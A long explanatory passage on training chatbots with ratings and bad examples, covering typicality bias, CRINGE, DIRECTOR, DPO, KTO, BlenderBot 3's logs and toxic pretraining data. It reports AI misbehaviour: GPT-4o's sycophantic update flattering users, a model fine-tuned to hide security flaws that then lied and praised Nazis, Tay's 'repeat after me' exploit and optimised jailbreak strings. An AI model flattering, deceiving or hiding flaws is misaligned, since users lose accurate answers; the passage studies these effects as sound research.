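Google's LaMDA chatbot, announced in 2021, avoided the problem of a scale with two bad ends by using separate ratings. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe. An irrelevant reply isn't sensible, while "I don't know" may be sensible but isn't specific. Google trained the model to predict these ratings, used the predictions to score 2.5 million turns from its pretraining dialogue, and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 that passed. In use, the chatbot also wrote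 several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and ranked the rest, giving sensibleness three times as much weight as either specificity or interest. Google's main comparisons combine the filtered data with this ranking, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

For SteerLM (2023), Nvidia trained one model on human ratings to score replies for attributes such as quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity and toxicity. It then trained a second model on replies with these scores in its input, so that a user could request, for example, high helpfulness and low toxicity. Nvidia reported that, in human and automatic evaluations, SteerLM's replies did better than those of many models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typicality wasn't among the attributes, although requesting creativity presumably discourages very ordinary replies.

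Developers now more often use ratings to build preference pairs or to reward a model during reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3's developers did. Having a model grade dialogue data, as in LaMDA, is still common, and Reflection's filtering of candidate answers is a recent example. None of these methods directly targets typical replies, but raters may reward them anyway.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

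Nvidia followed SteerLM with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used it to test whether raters favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and modelled the helpfulness rating R as

$$R = U + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

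U is the reply's real usefulness, and p_base is the probability that a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, gives to the reply. p_base serves as a measure of typicality because base models give high probabilities to ordinary text. If raters don't care about typicality, α should be 0. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. These positive values suggest that raters favour typical replies, which the researchers call typicality bias.

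The result is good evidence that helpfulness ratings rise with familiarity, but this may not all be bias. One of two equally correct replies can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign that reply a higher probability.

Training on such ratings can make a model's output less varied. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards replies with high ratings and penalises the model for moving away from where it started, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this scheme gives each reply a probability proportional to p_base × exp(R/β). Putting in the formula for R, without the noise, gives

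$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto e^{U/\beta} \, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

Here p_new is the trained model's probability for the reply, and γ is 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability among equally good replies towards those the base model already made likely. Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 2, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. If γ is 5, they become 97%, 3% and almost 0%. The measured values of α can't be put directly into this formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. The theory therefore predicts that likely replies will become more likely, but the HelpSteer result doesn't show by how much.

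The model can still produce the less common replies. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of them by asking for five replies, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, without making the models less accurate or less safe in their tests. A developer may therefore not need to retrain a model to make it less predictable.

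Other researchers explain the loss of diversity without assuming that raters are biased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that the penalty for moving away from the starting model passes on that model's bias. Under the formula above, if raters like two replies equally but the starting model produces one of them 80% of the time, the trained model will too. The paper shows that in some cases the imbalance can grow until one option disappears.

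In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety in models' output to fine-tuning on example replies, which uses no preference ratings. They had models write stories and measured how much the characters, places and plots varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. This comparison used released Qwen and Llama models, whose post-training also included preference training, so it can't separate the two causes. Their own fine-tuning runs are more convincing. Output became less varied as they used more examples and as the model fitted those examples better.

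Their remedy combines labels with loss masking. During pretraining, each document starts with a description of its topic and other features. Fine-tuning masks the loss on these descriptions, so the model keeps the wide range of topics it learned in pretraining. When someone asks for a story, the model generates a description, then writes a story to match. Models trained this way lost up to six times less diversity than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike with the Safe label, the model writes these descriptions itself, so the developer doesn't have to choose the right level of typicality in advance.

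The evidence is mixed on which training stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and training on preference pairs reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test got answers that all meant the same thing. That isn't always a fault, since some of those questions may have only one good answer. The paper also cites researchers who traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A narrow set of examples can evidently make a model repetitive even if raters don't prefer familiar text.

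Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output was more varied than the text they were meant to match, and that fine-tuning could correct both too much and too little variety. More variety isn't automatically better, so it makes sense for dialogue developers to compare a model's variety with that of good human replies.

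Developers can also build the correction into their preference data. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes several methods that do this, including DivPO, which favours replies that are rare but good. The replies must be good because rewarding rarity alone would favour the same gibberish that See and colleagues got from their highest weights.

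## Using low-rated replies as negative examples

A model can also learn what to avoid from low-rated replies. Developers now keep bad replies mainly because the usual methods for training assistants on human preferences need them. Negative examples have worked best when the model might have given the bad reply itself and training also included a better one. When researchers penalised a chatbot's offensive replies without giving it anything better to say, it became incoherent and was hardly any safer.

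### Contrasting a bad word with a likely one

The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of each token in a bad reply but doesn't favour any particular replacement. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, added one. At each token of a bad reply, their method takes the handful of tokens that the model currently ranks highest, leaves out the bad one, and picks one of the others at random, favouring the likelier ones. It then compares the two:

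$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alt}}}\right)$$

Here, s is a token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. The loss is small when the alternative token scores well above the bad one. The model still trains on good replies with the ordinary loss, and a weight sets how much the loss on bad replies adds to the total.

Suppose the model gives an insulting word a probability of 0.02 and an alternative word 0.03. The unlikelihood loss pushes the insult's raw score down with a strength of 0.02. CRINGE pushes it down with a strength of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.03), or 0.4, and pushes the alternative's score up equally hard. Both pushes fade once the insult is much less likely than the alternative. But the alternative is only the model's own guess, so it could be another insult.

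The method can also run in rounds. After the first round, the model generates new replies to the training contexts, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and the labelled replies are added to the training data for the next round.

### A classifier inside the model

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, instead gave the model a second output layer. The first layer predicts the next token as usual. The second, which learns from replies labelled good or bad, estimates for every possible next token whether the reply would still be good with that token added. Generation combines the two:

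$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(w)\; p_{\text{good}}(w)^{\gamma}$$

If the first layer gives "you" a probability of 0.5 and "sorry" 0.1, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.9, "sorry" becomes 3.6 times as likely as "you" when γ = 1. Anyone who has the model can set γ to 0 and get the ordinary language model back.

DIRECTOR's two layers share the rest of the network, so a reply took 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary model and 2 to 4 for two methods that steer each word with a separate classifier. Sharing also matters for safety. DIRECTOR gave safe replies to 90.3% of toxic messages, compared with 77.5% for a version that kept the language model frozen.

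Adolphs and colleagues compared both methods on the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. They measured safety on toxic comments from Wikipedia, and conversational quality by the word overlap between the model's replies and human replies in friendly chat (F1, here out of 100).

| Method | Safe replies to toxic comments | F1 in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Choosing the best of several drafts | 74.6% | 15.3 |
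| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

None of the three training methods made friendly conversation worse on this measure. The 99.9% is probably too high, because the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the model's drafts between rounds, although a check with Perspective gave a result in the same direction. In Arora and colleagues' study, people were stricter than the classifier. They judged 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the original model's 150 (36%).

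The printed examples also suggest that CRINGE's replies to abuse are fairly similar. All three begin "I'm sorry". The F1 test wouldn't detect this, because it uses only friendly conversations.

CRINGE also works on replies that people disliked for other reasons. In about 22,000 conversations, people marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad while talking to it. Training on these marks with CRINGE raised F1 from 14.9 to 17.8, while the unlikelihood loss reached 17.5.

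### Learning from pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually takes two steps. The developer trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces these two steps with one.

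The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best possible model, p_ref × exp(R/β), where p_ref is the starting model's probability and R the reward. Rearranging this gives the reward as β log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the context. The standard model of preferences says that people choose one reply over another with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Both replies answer the same context, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for a preference pair is

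$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the better reply and y_l the worse one. Suppose y_w is the offer to talk about paddleboarding, y_l is "So are you!", and β is 0.1.

| | Probability of the offer | Probability of "So are you!" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.693 |
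| Offer rises, insult falls | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.564 |
| Both fall | 0.00005 | 0.000625 | 0.564 |

In the second row, the offer is four times as likely as before and the insult a quarter as likely. In the third, the offer is half as likely and the insult 1/32 as likely. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the ratio of the two changes, which is 16 in each. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the good reply becomes more likely.

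### Learning from single ratings

Someone chatting with an assistant usually sees one reply and clicks a thumb, so live ratings rarely come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this case. With r = log(p/p_ref), it is

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))\right] & \text{for a good reply} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))\right] & \text{for a bad reply} \end{cases}$$

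The reference point z estimates how far the model has moved overall from its starting point, and the two λs set how much good and bad replies count. With z at 0 and both λs at 1, lowering the probability of "So are you!" from 0.02 to 0.005 reduces its loss from 0.5 to about 0.47.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it used the same data with the pairing removed. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good replies. They generally advise giving good replies at least as much total weight as bad ones, but suggest that giving bad replies more total weight may work better for preventing toxicity.

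The study also compared fine-tuning methods that use bad replies. Conditional training did worse than DPO, and the difference was statistically clear for models of 13 billion parameters or more. GPT-4 judged the replies on helpfulness and conciseness as well as harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about offensiveness in particular. It is consistent with the weak results from labels that developers introduced only in fine-tuning.

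### Ratings and messages from strangers

Microsoft's chatbot Tay became the standard warning about learning from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, promising it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), users had found that Tay would repeat whatever followed "repeat after me".

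That trick involved copying rather than training, so Tay is weaker evidence about learning from bad data than people often suppose. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the bot later produced offensive messages of its own, and that Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Developers who train on live ratings should expect similar efforts.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated users, half of them trolls, and assigned each about ten messages with known labels. Some trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, some marked everything as safe, and some wrote only subtly offensive messages and marked those as safe. The researchers then trained a safety classifier on 200 of these messages.

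To find the trolls, they split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then drop individual messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions, drop users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both. The table shows the error rates of the final classifiers.

| Messages removed | Mostly wrong labels | Everything marked safe | Only offensive messages, marked safe |
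|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| All troll messages (perfect knowledge) | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Without trolls, the error rate was 4%. Checking users as well as messages removed most of the damage from the first two kinds of troll, but made it worse with the third. No user had labelled subtle offence correctly in that data, so the models doing the checking had no correct examples to learn from.

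Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Scoring each message partly by the same person's other messages made the bad ones easier to find.

### Training on BlenderBot 3's log

Xu and colleagues at Meta took a fixed portion of BlenderBot 3's conversation log, covering August to November 2022, and decided afterwards how to use it. The model did not learn during the conversations themselves.

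Users had rated under 5% of the bot's replies, with likes and dislikes about equally common. Crowdworkers then judged a sample and called 89.7% of the liked replies good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones, so a like added only a little information. Dislikes were more informative, but the crowdworkers often disagreed with them. They thought 38% of the replies flagged as off topic were good, along with 46% of those flagged as inappropriate and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. When each reason is weighted by how common it was, the crowdworkers considered nearly half of the disliked replies good.

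Malice explains only part of this. Likes were less reliable in hostile conversations (80.9% of liked replies were good, compared with 91.7% elsewhere), but dislikes were about as reliable in both. Ordinary disagreement between raters probably matters more, and the user may also know better than a stranger whether a reply answered the question.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good. It agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time when trained on about 94,000 user ratings, 82.0% after they removed ratings from unreliable users, and 88.8% when trained on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings instead. The test favours training on crowdworker ratings because crowdworkers also supplied the test labels.

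They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 on different versions of the log, using the CRINGE loss for bad replies.

| Bot replies used in training | Replies the reward model rates good | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All, as good examples | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Rated by users, as good and bad examples | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Only those the reward model rates good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
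| All, as good or bad by the reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, plus a second round on the new model's replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Applying the users' ratings directly helped little because they covered so few replies. Extending the labels to every reply helped much more. In the first round, using the bad replies as negative examples barely changed the reward model score compared with filtering them out, which scored 90.3%. It did raise F1, which means the wording was closer to replies written by experts.

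Safety had to be handled separately. The next table shows how often a safety classifier classified the model's replies as safe in the most hostile conversations, along with the reward model's overall rating. Each row after the second shows the second row's model with something added.

| Training | Safe replies under hostility | Replies rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 83.3% |
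| Good and bad replies, one round | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Plus unsafe replies as negative examples | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Plus one stock safe reply as a good example | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Plus varied safe replies as good examples | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Plus varied safe replies, also used as negative examples in friendly chat | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Training on general ratings did not make the model safer, probably because offence was a small part of what the ratings measured. Adding unsafe replies as negative examples often made the model incoherent. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had learned what to avoid in a sensitive conversation but not what to say.

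The most useful negative examples were polite refusals that followed friendly messages. A model trained on only one stock refusal declined to discuss the subject far too often, much like the models that kept changing the subject. The researchers varied the refusal by naming something from the user's last message, then penalised the same kind of refusal when it followed a friendly message. The model learned from this contrast when to refuse.

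The full-size model (175 billion parameters) went through three rounds of CRINGE training, and well-rated replies from conversations with users who had been offensive were discarded. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3%, and 0.4% as inappropriate, down from 1.3%. These replies came from friendly contexts, so they don't show how the large model handled abuse. On the public website, likes rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies and dislikes fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, but users flagged slightly more replies as nonsensical.

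### Complaints in assistant logs

Users who don't click thumbs-up or thumbs-down often give feedback in their next message, for example by asking again or pointing out a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* finds that such feedback makes up more than half of users' messages later in a conversation, and that most of it is negative. It is hard to detect automatically. In fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

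The study then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on praised and criticised replies. On a benchmark of long, difficult requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one log and to 24.3 after training on another. The other model hardly changed with the first log but improved a lot with the second. Both did better after ordinary fine-tuning on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to random prompts from the same logs, so a stronger model's answers evidently helped more than users' feedback on the old ones.

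Giving GPT-4o-mini the complaint before it wrote a new answer didn't reliably help either. Models trained on these answers usually did better on short questions but always did worse on the difficult benchmark.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a missing condition, and had models revise the answers with and without a user's comment. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. Yet when another model compared the large model's two revisions, it more often preferred the one written without the comment.

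The judge did poorly even when the comment had clearly helped. When the large model fixed the error with the comment but not without it, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time. With real complaints from chat logs, it did so only 34% of the time, though some of the remaining verdicts were ties.

The results for planted errors are good evidence that model judges can miss real corrections. The evidence from real complaints is weaker because an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked, which favours the version written with access to the request. The automatic check for these complaints also agreed poorly with human annotators. The researchers revised single answers and didn't train a model on the feedback.

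Another problem for training is that, in the filtering step, only 47.9% of the real complaints seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't a bad reply. Treating it as a negative example would teach the model to avoid giving ordinary pasta recipes.

### Thumbs ratings and the sycophantic update

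OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025 after users complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the April 25 update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it says the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

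OpenAI didn't say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company's early view was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the flattery.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at several measures, including the thumbs ratings also used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off" but that the positive user results persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

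Likes are probably riskier to train on than dislikes. People usually dislike a reply because something is wrong with it, even if they disagree about what, but they may like one because it flatters them or goes along with an improper request. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. A developer could use dislikes to find faulty replies and have someone other than the raters choose better ones.

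### When a negative example teaches too little

Training on a bad reply does little good if the model would almost never have given it. The unlikelihood loss has almost no effect in that case, but DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, however rare the bad reply is. If training cuts a bad reply's probability from one in a million to one in a billion and leaves the good reply's probability unchanged, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.41. That is a bigger drop than in the paddleboarding example, but users would notice no difference unless the effect carried over to other replies.

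The BlenderBot 3 experiments support using a model's own mistakes as negative examples. Good and bad examples from public datasets gave no improvement, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the conversations being too different from those in the log. A second round using the new model's own replies gave a clear gain. For the same reason, a few hundred mildly rude replies from the chatbot being trained may be more useful than a collection of other chatbots' worst insults.

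KTO also learns little from replies whose probability has moved far from the reference point in either direction. This can help with noisy ratings, because if the model has become much less likely to give a reply that someone liked, the like may have been a mistake or a joke. But it can also make KTO ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

### When it teaches too much

Penalising a bad reply token by token, as the unlikelihood loss does, also suppresses harmless words. Training on pairs of good and bad replies with DPO partly avoids this. If both replies begin "He is such", those words have the same probability in each, so their contributions to the DPO loss cancel and the penalty starts where the replies diverge.

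However, training on very similar pairs can make the preferred reply less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train small and medium-sized models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the average worst case, and "Yes" became much more likely.

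DPO pushes the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two replies. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the shared part largely cancels, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. The loss still falls, as in the row of the earlier table where both probabilities drop.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this by removing the training pairs whose two replies had the most similar representations in the model, which worked better than adding the ordinary loss on the preferred reply.

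This matters for anyone who builds pairs by lightly editing rude replies, as SAFECONV's annotators did when they replaced an insult with "too impulsive". Such edits show exactly what was wrong, but the two versions may be too alike for DPO to use safely. Nobody in these studies tested that case. A developer can at least track the probability of the preferred replies during training, since the loss can fall even as those replies become less likely.

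## What happens to offensive text that is kept

Offensive text seems to have very different effects when it is a few percent of a pretraining corpus with billions of tokens than when it is most of a fine-tuning set with a few thousand examples. In one experiment, toxic text in pretraining made models easier to detoxify afterwards. In fine-tuning, small sets of bad examples have changed models' behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples, although adding an instruction to the examples prevents much of this.

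### Why toxic text might make a model easier to control

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model must be trained on a fair amount of toxic text to form a distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space, so the further the point lies in the "toxic" direction, the more toxic the text.

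Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues call the resulting overlap entanglement, and measure it for concept i as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v is a concept's direction, with a length of 1. Its entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to every other concept's direction and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, moving the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from slang, so the model may start to sound stilted. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units away from slang.

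The researchers first trained a tiny model with four dimensions on sequences that contained 12 features. Even the best arrangement of the features would have an average entanglement of 0.43, and the trained model's was about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on heavily filtered text would represent toxicity in a way that is poorly separated from other features, so suppressing it would damage other abilities.

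### Pretraining on 4chan

To test this on a real language model, they trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 the same and trained each version twice.

The 4chan text did little to general ability. For models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan and 32.8% when it made up 20%. (Guessing would score 25%.)

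The 4chan data also helped the models recognise toxicity, as one would expect from the experiments on filtering and SLUNG. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to identify toxic statements in ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. When 4chan made up 25% of the training data, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them were highly accurate. This fits the theory about entanglement but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny model.

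They then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method was activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text, without changing its weights. They picked 30 attention heads and, at every token, shifted each one's activity away from the toxic direction by a fixed amount. For comparison, they tried instructing the models to be respectful, ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, and DPO on general preference pairs.

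The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Perspective scored their continuations of 3,000 openings from each test on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a method damages the model.

| Method | ToxiGen: C4 only / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only / 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
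| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without any of these methods, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4. With any of them, it was less toxic, although the difference was small after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. With more 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again, but remained less toxic than the steered C4 model.

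### How strong the evidence is

Steering at a given strength damaged the model trained on 4chan more than the C4 model, so comparing them at the same strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model no longer has an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3, compared with 13.3 for the C4 model), but it still has a large one on ToxiGen (8.2, compared with 19.8).

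The results on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts may disagree because the classifiers were trained on ToxiGen to detect toxicity. If the steering used the same directions as the classifiers, it was tuned to that kind of text, and RealToxicityPrompts is the better guide to how well it works elsewhere. Weak steering still gave the 4chan model an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts and barely increased loss.

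The DPO results are more convincing. After DPO, the 4chan model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the C4 model's, and their losses were nearly the same. Even 5% 4chan data reduced the score from 29.7 to 19.9 with no increase in loss. These results are also more practical, since most developers now use some form of preference training.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, at least 80% of attacks succeeded against either model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 attacks on each.

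The models were very small by current standards, and 4chan is an extreme source with a distinctive style. A model might learn to recognise and suppress that style without getting much better at detecting polite insults. The proportion of toxic text is also unusually high, since only about 4% of Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. To reach 10%, a developer would probably have to add toxic text deliberately, which is different from deciding not to filter.

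Anyone who downloads such a model and turns off the steering also gets a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### A second test of toxicity labels

The same study retested MEDA and INST, the two kinds of toxicity label that Prabhumoye and colleagues added during pretraining. Both worked well on ToxiGen, where MEDA reduced the score from 41.4 to 22.0 and INST reduced it to 19.0. They barely helped on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 28.3 and 30.1 compared with 31.2 for the C4 model. They also raised the loss to 2.71 and 2.73, more than weak steering did.

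This is much worse than the original result, in which INST cut the chance of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts by more than half. The labels may explain MEDA's worse result. Li and colleagues used the exact Perspective score, and Prabhumoye and colleagues had also found that exact scores worked far less well than two fixed values. That doesn't explain INST's result, because INST still had just two labels.

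The models may also have seen too little toxic text to learn the contrast. Li and colleagues don't specify which corpus they labelled, but if it was C4 alone, few examples would have had the toxic label. The original models were also trained on a different corpus, and the two studies summarised toxicity differently. The retest is a reason to doubt that labels work equally well everywhere, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

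Changes to Perspective also make the absolute scores hard to compare, so Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran every method they compared in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their method makes small changes to the numerical representation of the user's prompt, checks whether the reply becomes less toxic, and repeats this a few times. It reduced toxicity in several ordinary pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters without needing to find a toxic direction inside them. Adding toxic text to pretraining is therefore not the only way to make a model easier to steer.

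### Later pretraining experiments

Later work supports part of the argument. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added the explanations and refusals that Maini and colleagues had made from harmful pages, either from the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it.

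The model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. Under ordinary generation, the safest models were trained on safe text first, with the rewritten material introduced later. Starting earlier made it easier for simple classifiers to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity, and made Maini and colleagues' warning tag work better.

These results support the idea that a model needs to learn about harmful material to handle it well. But Sam and colleagues used mostly rewritten material and tested harmful requests, not rudeness, so their experiment doesn't show that a developer should keep the original insults.

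Two other approaches try to remove toxicity from the training signal. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic passages before training and tries to preserve their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten text were substantially less toxic, wrote slightly worse, and performed almost the same on other tasks. The method in *IF-GUIDE* reduced toxicity more than training on preference pairs did. Neither result contradicts Li and colleagues, since both methods leave most of the surrounding information in the corpus. But they weaken the practical case for adding raw toxic text, because there are other ways to make a model less toxic.

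Pretraining choices also offer limited protection against bad data in fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. The models differed in their pretraining, and they included one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. All four began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including the models that had behaved best beforehand.

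### Bad examples in a small fine-tuning set

This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples is called emergent misalignment. The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

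Fine-tuning on insecure code had not simply removed the model's safety training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The latter complied but did not show the broader misbehaviour of the insecure-code models, which usually still refused openly harmful requests.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. In the discussion under *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a blog post about training on toilet humour, one commenter compares this to updating a belief about who is speaking. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the speaker being a polite assistant and 1% to it being a rude character, and a certain insult is 100 times as likely from the rude character. After one such insult, the probability of the rude character rises to about 50%, and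 after two, to 99%. Real training changes a model much more slowly, but the example shows why a few thousand replies could affect everything the model writes, since a rude character has opinions and habits besides the words in the training examples.

In pretraining, by contrast, a model is trained on text from millions of speakers. An insult on 4chan is evidence of how people write there, but weak evidence of how an assistant should answer. This could explain why the same kind of text has such different effects at the two stages, though nobody has compared the stages directly using the same offensive replies.

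### Swearing and toilet humour

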